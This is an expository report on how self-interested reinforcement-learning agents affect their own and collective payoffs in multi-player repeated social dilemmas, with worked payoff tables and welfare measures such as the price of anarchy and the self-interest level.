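# Own payoff and collective welfare among learning agents in multi-player repeated social dilemmas

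## The games, the players and the question

A social dilemma is a game in which each player earns more by acting selfishly, but every player prefers the outcome where all cooperate to the one where nobody does. Overfishing, deforestation and internet congestion all have this structure. Game theorists have studied such games since 1950, and many of the players are now computer programs that learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive. When such a program plays the same game repeatedly with several others, an observer can track both its own payoff and collective welfare, which usually means the sum of everyone's payoffs (other measures exist, and they can give different results). Both may rise together, but a program that gets steadily better at earning for itself may also reduce collective welfare, and sometimes its own payoff as well.

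### From two players to many

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and Albert Tucker later turned into a story about two prisoners. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defection dominates cooperation, meaning that a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). But if both defect, each earns 1 when they could have had 3. Neither can do better by changing only its own move, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and in this game it is the only one.

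Tcaci and Huyck, in *Navigating the N-Person Prisoners’ Dilemma*, stretch these four numbers over a group of N players. If k of the other N − 1 players cooperate, a cooperator earns 3k/(N − 1) and a defector earns 1 + 4k/(N − 1). Defecting is therefore better by 1 + k/(N − 1), a lead that grows from 1 when nobody else cooperates to 2 when everybody else does. With three players the payoffs are these:

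| Cooperators among the three | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | – | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

In general, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 + k/(N − 1) and the others together lose 4 − k/(N − 1), so the total falls by 3 − 2k/(N − 1). This drop is between 1 and 3 for any group size, but in larger groups the others' loss is spread over more players. In a group of 25 where everyone else cooperates, the defector gains 2 and each of the other 24 loses an eighth of a point.

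These payoffs belong to a wider class, which *Smale Strategies For The N-Person Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) defines by three assumptions. The first is that the payoffs to both moves rise with the number of cooperators, and the second is that any single cooperator would do better by defecting if the others kept their moves. The third concerns the group's mean payoff.

In the public goods game, cooperating means paying into a common pot. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rules: each contributor pays a fixed cost, the game multiplies the payments by a factor greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, and everyone gets an equal share, contributor or not. With four players, a cost of 1 and a factor of 2, each contribution returns 0.5 to every player, including the contributor, so contributing always lowers the contributor's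 own payoff by 0.5 and raises the total by 1. If all four contribute, each ends up with 1. If one holds back, that player gets 1.5, the other three get 0.5 each, and the total drops from 4 to 3. Unlike in the table, the temptation to defect is the same no matter how many others cooperate.

In shared-resource games, the harm from selfish play comes later. These games are based on the tragedy of the commons, in which each farmer gains by grazing one more cow on common land until the land can feed none. Harvest is the version that recurs in work on learning agents, and *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) uses it as a test. Agents walk around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many remain nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Selfishness in Harvest is a pattern of behaviour over many steps, since no single move counts as defection. An agent that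 strips a patch also leaves itself fewer apples to collect later, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent was selfish or merely short-sighted.

### Repetition, and whom a move reaches

When a game is repeated, players can react to what others did in earlier rounds, so each player has to weigh today's payoff against later ones. One way to model this is to let the game continue after each round with a fixed probability δ. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average (*State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games*, 2021), so a 90% chance of continuing means ten rounds on average. Learning agents use a discount factor, γ, which follows the same arithmetic. A reward t rounds away is multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, earning 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. At γ = 0 it is worth 3, because only the current round counts, and the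 learner would take a 5 today even if the others retaliated for many rounds afterward. Whether the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation depends on γ and on how the other players respond.

In a group of three or more, the rules must also settle whom a move reaches. In pairwise play each player chooses a separate action towards each of the others, so that the group is really a bundle of two-player games. In group play each player chooses one action and it affects everybody. (Tcaci and Huyck call these pairwise and neighbourhood voting.)

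Payoffs hardly differ between pairwise and group play. Wu has each agent play a single action against every other member of its group and receive the mean of the two-player payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this rule gives exactly Tcaci and Huyck's group formulas. The difference is in how precisely a player can respond to defection. In pairwise play, a player can stop cooperating with the defector and keep cooperating with the rest. In group play, the same response also harms those who cooperated, and it looks to the other players like another defection. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, give this as one reason why research has mostly focused on two players. A player can try to shape a single partner's behaviour through reward and punishment, but one player's influence is hard to discern in a large group.

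### How a learner learns

Q-learning is the simplest of the common methods. The learner keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise and a column for each action. An entry, written Q(s, a), is its current estimate of all the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. In a three-player game the situation might be what everyone did last round, which makes eight rows. Tcaci and Huyck describe a learner that looks back two rounds and so needs 64. After each round the learner corrects one entry, by a rule that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, write as follows (in slightly different symbols):

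new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best entry in the next row)]

Here r is the reward just received and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9, and suppose that all three players cooperated last round. In the row for that outcome, the learner's table holds 22 for cooperating and 20 for defecting. The learner defects anyway while the other two cooperate, so it earns 5. The next row is "I defected, they cooperated", and the best entry there is 12 because the others retaliated on earlier visits. The bracket comes to 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8, and the entry for defecting moves a tenth of the way towards it, from 20 to 19.58, even though the learner has just received the highest payoff in the game. If the others never retaliated, the best entry in the next row might be 22, and the same payoff of 5 would raise the entry for defecting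 to 20.48.

The learner sometimes defects even when its table gives cooperation the higher value, because a learner that only ever takes the action it currently rates highest will never discover that it has misjudged the alternatives. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, it picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the table. This creates a problem peculiar to social dilemmas. With two actions and ε = 0.1, a learner that has settled on cooperating still defects in one round out of twenty on average, and its partners cannot tell whether a defection is exploratory or deliberate.

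In a fixed environment, Q-learning provably converges on the correct values, given enough visits to every entry and suitable learning rates. That guarantee no longer holds when other players are learning too. An independent learner, which pursues only its own reward, treats the other players as part of its environment, and that environment changes every time one of them improves its policy (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*). The 12 in the example is based on how two other players behaved in the past. If they have since stopped retaliating, the 12 is wrong, and the learner can find that out only by defecting again. Meanwhile, changes in its own behavior make their tables out of date. The review also reports a more hopeful argument, that a growing population of changing players can push each agent into useful exploration it would never have done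 alone.

A policy-gradient learner stores its behaviour directly, for instance as a probability of cooperating after each possible outcome, and adjusts it in the direction that raises its expected discounted reward. It can therefore settle on cooperating 70% of the time, whereas a Q-learner settles on one action per row of its table, except when it explores. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches by using estimated values to guide changes in the policy. More importantly for this report, neither Q-learning nor policy-gradient updates include a term for what the other players earn. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls an agent that climbs the gradient of its own reward a "Selfish Learner", and the label fits an independent Q-learner just as well.

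### The other players

Experimenters often place a learner among players whose rules never change, because only then can they work out which behaviour would give the learner the highest payoff. These fixed players include cooperators, which always cooperate, and defectors, which always defect. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that rational agents will raise their own welfare at the expense of any agent that cooperates unconditionally.

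A conditional cooperator cooperates only if enough others did so before. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, the winner of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which opens by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. A group has no single move to copy, so Tcaci and Huyck's version cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the other players who cooperated last round. A lone defection among 25 players then lowers each such player's chance of cooperating by about four percentage points, a much milder penalty than the certain retaliation of two-player tit-for-tat. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test scenarios for learning agents, includes harder variants, such as a partner who occasionally defects by accident and one who starts out defecting and switches to tit-for-tat only if the learner punishes it. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional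 cooperators* (2025) also mixes fixed and learning players in one population, where some players on a lattice follow a rigid conditional rule and their neighbours use Q-learning.

A greedy player chooses the action with the highest immediate payoff, given what the others did last round. It keeps no table of learned values and ignores future payoffs. The name is unrelated to epsilon-greedy exploration. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, defecting always has the highest immediate payoff, so a greedy player always defects. An experiment that lists greedy players and defectors as separate opponents in that game therefore tests the same strategy twice.

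They differ only where the best immediate move depends on what others do. Fatima and colleagues count such games as social dilemmas too, using a looser definition that does not require defection to dominate. In their example of Chicken, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 4 against the cooperator's 2. A greedy player therefore cooperates against a defector, since 2 beats 1, and defects against a cooperator, since 4 beats 3. In their Stag Hunt, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a lone defector earns 3 against the cooperator's 1. The best reply is always to match the other player, so after the opening move a greedy player behaves exactly like tit-for-tat.

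The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes a version for larger groups, in which 25 people support a proposal that passes if 13 of them vote. Voting is worth the effort only for someone who sees exactly 12 others voting. A group of defectors would never pass the proposal from any starting point, but the outcome for a group of greedy players depends on how many voted in the previous round. If 13 voted, each of them sees 12 others and votes again, the remaining 12 stay at home, and the proposal passes every time. If 14 voted, each voter sees 13 others and concludes that their own vote makes no difference, so nobody votes in the next round or any later one.

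Unlike all of these, the learner changes its rule with experience. It can end up behaving like any of them, depending on which players it plays with.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether selfish learning hurts the group combines three separate questions: whether the learner finds the action with the highest payoff for itself, whether that action lowers the other players' payoffs, and whether it lowers the total payoff.

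Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. If 14 people vote where 13 would be enough, a learner that discovers it can stay at home saves itself the trouble and raises the total without taking anything from anyone. A learner can also raise the total while harming another player. If the lone defector's payoff in the two-player dilemma is raised from 5 to 7, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 4 and the cooperator loses 3, so the total rises from 6 to 7. Researchers commonly rule this out by requiring that mutual cooperation give each player more than the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. The standard payoffs meet this condition, with 3 against 2.5. A learner may also fail to find its own best action. If it keeps defecting among players who retaliate, because it discounts the future too steeply or has explored too little, it can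 lower both the total and its own long-run payoff.

Exploitation is an outcome in which a learner gains and the other players lose, compared with the learner cooperating. With the payoffs in the table, a learner playing with two cooperators exploits them if it learns to defect. Its payoff rises from 3 to 5, each cooperator's falls from 3 to 1.5, and the total falls from 9 to 8. Mutual loss is an outcome in which selfish learning leaves everyone worse off, including the learners. If all three players are learners, each faces the same temptation to defect, and if they all do, each earns 1 and the total is 3. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, describe the two-player case, where two learners who each maximise their own success can reach a result that is bad for both.

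We cannot distinguish exploitation from mutual loss using a single figure for lost welfare, although the two call for different responses. An exploiter has no reason of its own to stop. Players caught in mutual loss would all gain from a joint change, but none can gain by changing first.

The two terms also rest on different comparisons. Exploitation compares the outcome with what would have happened if the learner had cooperated and the other players had behaved the same way. Mutual loss compares it with the outcome when everybody cooperates. When three learners all defect, each gets 1 point more than if it alone had cooperated, and its defection leaves each of the others 2 points worse off. Each also gets 2 points less than if all three had cooperated.

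## How the gap between own payoff and group payoff is measured

To check for exploitation, an experimenter replaces the learner with a cooperator, keeps the other players fixed, and records the changes in the payoff in the learner's position, the other players' payoffs, and the group total.

In the N-player game from the previous section, defecting gains the learner 1 + k/(N − 1) and costs the others 4 − k/(N − 1), where k is the number of other players who cooperate. With five players the swap looks like this:

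| Cooperators among the other four | Learner gains | Others lose | Total if the learner cooperates | Total if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 14 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The learner gains most from defecting when the group loses least. Defecting among four cooperators gains it 2 and lowers the group's total by only 1, because the learner receives most of what the others lose. Defecting among four defectors gains it 1 and lowers the total by 3. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that defecting among cooperators is less serious, even though it is more profitable for the learner.

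In a repeated game, holding the others fixed means holding their rules fixed, since their moves may depend on what the learner does. Suppose the other four play the probabilistic group version of tit-for-tat. If the learner always cooperates, so does everyone else, and each player earns 3 a round. If it always defects, eventually nobody cooperates in a round, and after that nobody ever does. The learner then earns 1 a round instead of 3, the others earn 4 between them instead of 12, and the total is 5 instead of 15. The learner gains 2 by defecting in a single round, but always defecting loses it 2 a round in the long run, so always defecting is not exploitation here.

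The others' loss of 8 has two parts. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) uses the term residual welfare for the total payoff of everyone except one deviating player, and considers which moves by the others would maximize it. When the learner defects, the other four would get their highest total, 9, if they all kept cooperating. The learner's defection therefore lowers their total from 12 to 9, and their retaliation lowers it further to 4.

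If the other players are also learning, the experimenter must choose whether to freeze their learned policies when replacing the learner with a cooperator, or to retrain the whole group with the cooperator in place. The results can differ greatly, because only retraining captures how the learner's behaviour shaped what the others learned.

### Different ways of adding up payoffs

Summing payoffs treats a point as equally valuable whoever gets it. This requires what Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, describe as a common currency that all players value equally. If one player's rewards are three times as large as everyone else's for the same outcomes, the sum mostly reflects that player's rewards. The sum also ignores distribution, so 14 points count the same whether or not the players share them evenly.

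Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, therefore report the total, divided by the number of time steps, alongside a measure of equality. They base it on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of players) / (2N × total payoff)

Here Rᵢ is player i's payoff over the whole episode. The measure equals 1 when everyone earns the same, and it makes sense only if the total is positive. A simpler way to account for distribution is to use the lowest payoff in the group. Nash welfare, a compromise between the sum and the minimum, multiplies the payoffs together, or equivalently adds up their logarithms, so an extra point counts for more when it goes to a poorer player. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*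 (2026) treats the sum and the sum of logarithms as two cases of one general formula, and describes the outcomes that the logarithms favour as fair. Nash welfare is unsuitable when payoffs are negative, and a single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other players earn.

These measures can disagree even about the basic five-player game:

| Cooperators | Payoffs | Total | Equality | Lowest | Product |
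|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 each | 15 | 1 | 3 | 243 |
| 4 | 2.25 each; defector 5 | 14 | 0.84 | 2.25 | 128 |
| 1 | 0; defectors 2 each | 8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 each | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the last cooperator defects, the total falls from 8 to 5, the largest drop any single defection causes in this game, but equality, the lowest payoff and the product all rise. Equality is an especially poor guide on its own because universal defection gets the same perfect score as universal cooperation. The choice of measure can also determine whether a game counts as a dilemma. Willis and colleagues count a game as one only if cooperation raises welfare whatever the others do, and they point out that the prisoner's dilemma fails this condition if welfare means the lowest payoff.

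Perolat and colleagues add two measures for games in which agents harvest a shared resource that regrows. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that strips the resource early gets a low score, but the measure takes no account of amounts, so agents who each found a single apple near the end would score very well. Peace applies to a version in which agents can hit each other with a beam that removes the victim from play for 25 steps. It is the average number of agents in play:

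peace = (N × T − total steps that agents spend out of play) / T

where T is the length of the episode. More peace need not mean more welfare: in their experiments the total recovered while peace declined, because removing agents relieved the pressure on the apples.

### Why the cooperation rate is a poor substitute

The cooperation rate is a reasonable proxy for group payoff in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where every extra cooperator raises the total, but it can mislead in other games. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 9 while the cooperator gets −1. Two players who always cooperate get 3 each per round. If they take turns defecting, they cooperate only 50% of the time, but each averages (9 − 1)/2 = 4.

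McAvoy and colleagues simulated pairs of learners in this game. Two selfish learners typically failed to cooperate at all, but when one of them pursued a mixture of total payoff and equality, the pair usually discovered the alternation. They also tried a game in which cooperating is always the better move for the individual. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. When the players differ, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector 0.5. In this game, more than 99% of selfish pairs received 1 each by both cooperating, while more than 99% of the mixed pairs reached 1.25 each by alternating. Ranking the pairs by cooperation rate would therefore put the selfish pairs first, even though their payoffs were lower.

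Enforcing cooperation can also lower the group's total payoff. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) models a population of 50 players who play a prisoner's dilemma and tend to copy whoever does well. Some cooperators give up 1 unit of payoff to punish defectors or, in another version, to reward fellow cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward produced higher total payoffs in most cases. Making punishment harsher, with the punisher still giving up 1 unit, usually lowered the total.

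In a second model, an outside institution funds the incentives, and its spending counts against welfare. When 30% of the institution's spending on rewards was wasted, net welfare peaked at a cooperation level of about one half, even though larger rewards would have increased cooperation further. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) also subtracts the institution's spending, and notes that existing models of such interventions largely overlook this spending. Players in these models imitate others instead of learning from their own rewards, but the same accounting problem arises wherever players spend resources to reward or punish each other.

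### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows the incentives in a whole group by plotting the payoffs to cooperating and to defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. In the five-player game, the payoff to cooperating rises from 0 to 3 and the payoff to defecting rises from 1 to 5.

The picture shows the swap comparison. The vertical gap between the lines is what the learner gains by defecting, and the slopes give the others' losses. When the learner defects, every other player moves one step to the left along its own line, so each other cooperator loses 0.75 and each other defector loses 1. The game is a dilemma because the defector's line is higher everywhere, yet each player gets 3 if all cooperate (the right-hand end of the cooperator's line) and only 1 if all defect (the left-hand end of the defector's line).

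In other games the lines cross. If cooperating gives the higher payoff when few others cooperate and defecting gives the higher payoff when many do, as in Chicken, the group tends towards a mixture of cooperation and defection. If the reverse holds, as in Stag Hunt, the group can end up with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, depending on where it starts. The two lines do not directly show the group's total payoff, so Perolat and colleagues draw a third line for the average payoff of all players.

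The diagram assumes that only the number of cooperators matters, not who they are. In a simulated world, where cooperating takes more than a single move, researchers train complete policies, label some cooperative and others selfish, and measure what each kind earns in groups of different composition. The results apply only to those policies and can change with further training. When Perolat and colleagues compared agents that used the beam with agents that did not, the incentives changed between 500 and 3,000 episodes of training. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, although the average payoff was highest when seven agents did not use it.

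### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists often measure the damage from selfish play by the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total payoff divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. For games about costs, the ratio is inverted. In one round of the N-player game, the best total is 3N and the only equilibrium gives N, so the price of anarchy is 3 for any group size.

The textbook example is Pigou's road network. Drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes as many hours as the fraction of drivers who use it. The second is never slower, so everyone takes it and the trip takes an hour. If half of them took the first road, the average would be 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) interprets this as a prediction that independently trained agents will overload a shared resource by exactly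 this factor, and that better optimisation will not help. It also warns that giving selfish learners more actions can lower welfare at equilibrium, so a worse result with more options does not necessarily mean that training went wrong.

That prediction holds only if the agents reach the equilibrium. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) proposes a "price of learning", which compares the expected cost of the agents' current policies with the lowest possible cost, so it applies at any stage of training. Many theoretical guarantees concern play averaged over time, but *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that learning rules with the best possible such guarantees can still behave chaotically, even in very small games.

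When the game is repeated and players care enough about the future, the threat of retaliation can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, while mutual defection remains one. The price of anarchy is still 3, but the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst, is 1. Neither figure can be used to predict which outcome a group of learners will reach.

The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in the five-player game changes nobody's incentives, but the price of anarchy drops from 3 to 65/55, or about 1.2. Subtracting 1 from every payoff leaves zero in the denominator. In most large games nobody can calculate the price of anarchy, because that requires finding both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) derives an upper bound on a local version, which covers only the outcomes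 along the agents' next learning step. The agents can estimate this bound as they train. The paper also derives a bound for a version that uses the largest individual loss instead of the total.

### How much self-interest a game can bear

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses, but not how hard it would be to prevent the loss. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, address that question by adding a multiple α of the group's total to every player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the best total becomes a Nash equilibrium. They prove that it depends on the appeal factor, the deviator's gain divided by the fall in total welfare. The appeal factor is the swap comparison applied to a player who leaves the best outcome. In the N-player game, a player who leaves full cooperation gains 2 and lowers the group's total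 by 1, so the selfishness level is 2. With α = 2 and five players, a player gets 3 + 2 × 15 = 33 under full cooperation and 5 + 2 × 14 = 33 by defecting alone.

*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives the selfishness level of a two-player dilemma as (T − R)/(2R − T), where T is the lone defector's payoff and R is the payoff for mutual cooperation. With T = 5 and R = 3, the level is 2. If T is no greater than R, as in Stag Hunt, the level is 0.

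Adding players can make cooperation easier or harder to achieve, depending on the game. In one game that Apt and Schäfer analyze, each cooperator pays c to give b to every other player. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which falls as the number of players n grows because each act of cooperation benefits more people. In the public goods game, the players divide a fixed benefit from each contribution, so the level rises with n. With a multiplier of 2, it is 0.5 for four players and 0.8 for ten. In their model of the tragedy of the commons, the level is infinite. When the group uses the resource at the rate that maximizes total payoff, a small increase in one player's use barely reduces that total, but the player's own gain is proportional to the increase. The ratio of the player's gain to the group's loss therefore grows without limit as the increase shrinks.

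The self-interest level expresses the same idea as a sharing contract. Willis and colleagues let every player keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others, so that player i ends up with

s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(N − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is the better choice for every player, whatever the others do, though a player may be indifferent at exactly that value. In this kind of dilemma, the level is at least 1/N, because at s = 1/N every player receives an equal share of the total payoff, and cooperation raises that total.

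For the N-player game it follows from the swap comparison. A defector keeps a share s of its gain, and gives up (1 − s)/(N − 1) of what the others lose. Cooperating is at least as good if

s × [1 + k/(N − 1)] ≤ (1 − s)/(N − 1) × [4 − k/(N − 1)]

The condition is hardest to meet when everyone else cooperates, because the gain from defecting is then largest and the others' loss smallest. Setting k = N − 1 gives 2s ≤ 3(1 − s)/(N − 1), so s ≤ 3/(2N + 1). Two players can each keep at most 3/5 of their reward, five players 3/11, and 25 players 3/51, or about 6%. In the five-player case, a lone defector would keep 3/11 of its own 5 points and receive 2/11 of the 9 points that the others earn, for a total of 3, the same as it would get by cooperating.

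The falling share makes large groups look much more selfish than they are. At the self-interest level, each player weights a point for any other player two-thirds as much as a point for itself, whatever the value of N. The share falls only because there are more players to share with. The selfishness level of 2 implies the same weight, because each player then counts its own payoff three times and each other player's payoff twice.

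The two measures differ in games where cooperation depends on trust. Consider a Stag Hunt in which two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0. The selfishness level is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. The self-interest level is 2/3 because players must share some of their payoffs to make cooperation worthwhile for a player who expects the other to defect.

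Equal sharing can also make players give up more of their payoff than necessary. Willis and colleagues describe a ring of players in which defecting earns 1 and cooperating gives 3 to a single neighbour. Under equal sharing, cooperation is worthwhile only if each player keeps at most 3/(n + 2) of its own payoff, which is 3/7 in a group of five. If players share only with the one whose cooperation benefits them, each can keep up to 3/4, however large the ring. Both kinds of sharing require binding agreements, and neither calculation accounts for retaliation, which may make cooperation worthwhile without sharing.

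### Measuring the level by training agents

In a simulated world, nobody can list all the policies and compare their payoffs. Roesch and colleagues define a selfishness level for two-player games of this sort as the highest level at any critical moment, but it was too complex to calculate for the worlds they tested, so they set α by hand. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate the self-interest level by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They train agents to be selfish, then make them share a growing portion of their rewards until the group's payoff recovers.

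The researchers began training with a single agent and added others one at a time, so that the agents understood the environment before they had to deal with a full group. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own reward. Once the group was complete, the researchers lowered s in steps until every agent valued the others' rewards as much as its own. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 time steps, and they repeated the whole procedure five times with different random seeds. They deliberately started from selfish policies because, if even these agents came to cooperate, the incentives were probably strong enough to move any group away from selfish play.

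The first experiments used Commons Harvest, a version of the apple-gathering game Harvest. With two to four players, the apples kept growing in all five runs, but with five to seven the group collapsed. An agent that takes an apple gets the whole benefit, while everyone shares the harm from slower regrowth. In larger groups, the agent's own share of that harm became small enough to ignore. Agents who overharvested earned more at first, but then the others did the same. Soon they were eating all the apples early in each episode and everyone was worse off, which makes this a case of mutual loss.

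In Clean Up, apples grow only while agents keep a river clean. There was no collapse in this game, but more sharing still raised the total reward. The table gives the average total reward for seven players near the turning point in each game, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
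| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 (504) |

The researchers set the self-interest level at the largest share whose average was not significantly worse than the best average in the same game. This put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The matrix game with seven players has a level of 3/15, or 0.2, so both of these games require somewhat less sharing. A recording of one Clean Up run clearly showed the change in behaviour. Before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the others collected.

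The recovery in Commons Harvest was far from complete, since even the best groups of seven collected less than one agent could on its own. Under full sharing, all seven would have earned more if six had stayed idle and one had harvested using the policy it had learned alone. The benchmark for full cooperation is therefore what these learners collected when they shared everything, which is less than the environment could yield.

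The difference between the two games also depends on the significance threshold. The researchers rejected a share if the p-value was below 0.1. In Clean Up, the p-value at 0.29 was 0.06. Under the more usual 0.05 threshold, that share would have passed, and the estimate for Clean Up would have been 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. With only five runs per setting, the test can easily miss a real shortfall, so the estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. When training started from agents that had only ever been alone, groups also learned to cooperate at a share slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimate is best understood as the level at which these particular learners could move away from selfish play.

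The method also showed that the game Externality Mushrooms only looked like a dilemma. In it, five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, or 0.4 each. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total, although it should have raised it by encouraging the agents to eat green mushrooms. A Schelling diagram of the trained policies showed that welfare was highest with one defector, and that agents were generally better off with the cooperative policy anyway.

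Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when others eat the new green mushrooms and it receives its share of the points. Agents that trained in the full group from the start never learned this, because the reward came too long after the act. They ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, although each would have gained by switching. Agents that had started alone, when a green mushroom was worth 2 points to its eater, learned to prefer green and kept doing so as the group grew. The agents that ate red were therefore failing to pursue even their own interests, although they looked like selfish agents harming each other.

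## What theory predicts for self-interested learners

A learner that pursues only its own reward will, if it learns well, settle on the behaviour that earns it the most reward against the other players. That behaviour depends mostly on whether the others react to the learner's actions.

### When the other players never react

Suppose the others are a mix of cooperators and defectors, so the same k of them cooperate in every round. In the N-player game from the earlier sections, defecting earns the learner 1 + k/(N − 1) more than cooperating in each round. The learner's move never affects k, so defecting brings no retaliation and is the better choice for any discount factor γ. Adding greedy players changes nothing, because they always defect in this game.

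When the opponents' strategies are fixed, the learner's environment is fixed too, so Q-learning's convergence guarantee applies. Suppose both opponents always cooperate and γ = 0.9. The learner does best by earning 5 in every round, which has a discounted value of 50. Defecting now and playing as well as possible afterwards is worth 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 50, while cooperating now is worth 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48. The table's entries for defecting and cooperating approach these values in every row, whatever happened in the previous round. The learner therefore ends up exploiting both cooperators, and a better algorithm would only reach the same outcome sooner.

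### How patient a learner must be

Now suppose a share x of the other players react to defection. Each of them cooperates until the learner or another reacting player defects, and then always defects. The remaining players always defect, and the reacting players ignore those defections.

If the learner always cooperates, it earns 3x per round, which is worth 3x/(1 − γ). If it defects, it earns 1 + 4x once and then 1 in every later round, because by then everybody is defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if

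3x/(1 − γ) ≥ 1 + 4x + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting terms gives 4xγ ≥ 1 + x, or

γ ≥ (1 + x)/(4x)

Postponing the defection doesn't help, since the learner faces the same choice in every round. For a group of five, the results are as follows:

| Others who react | x | γ needed | Learner's payoff per round if it cooperates | Group total if it cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
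| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.58 | 2.25 | 14 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | none is enough | 0.75 | 10.5 |

At x = 1/3 the formula gives exactly 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Cooperating then earns the learner 1 per round, the same as universal defection, so the others can't deter it from defecting by threatening to defect themselves. If x is smaller, the learner is better off when everyone defects.

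An impatient learner can greatly reduce the group's payoff here. With two reacting players, two defectors and γ = 0.7, cooperating is worth 1.5/0.3 = 5 and defecting is worth 3 + 0.7/0.3, or about 5.33. The learner therefore defects, and the group's total falls from 12.5 to 10.5 in that round and to 5 in every later round. In discounted terms, the learner gains at the others' expense. Averaged over a long game, however, its payoff per round falls from 1.5 to 1, so by that measure it has hurt itself too. The two permanent defectors lose most, each dropping from 4 to 1 per round.

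The calculation assumes that the learner never defects by accident. If it explores with ε = 0.1, cooperation with players this unforgiving would last only about twenty rounds on average. Nearly all its later experience would come from rounds after cooperation had broken down.

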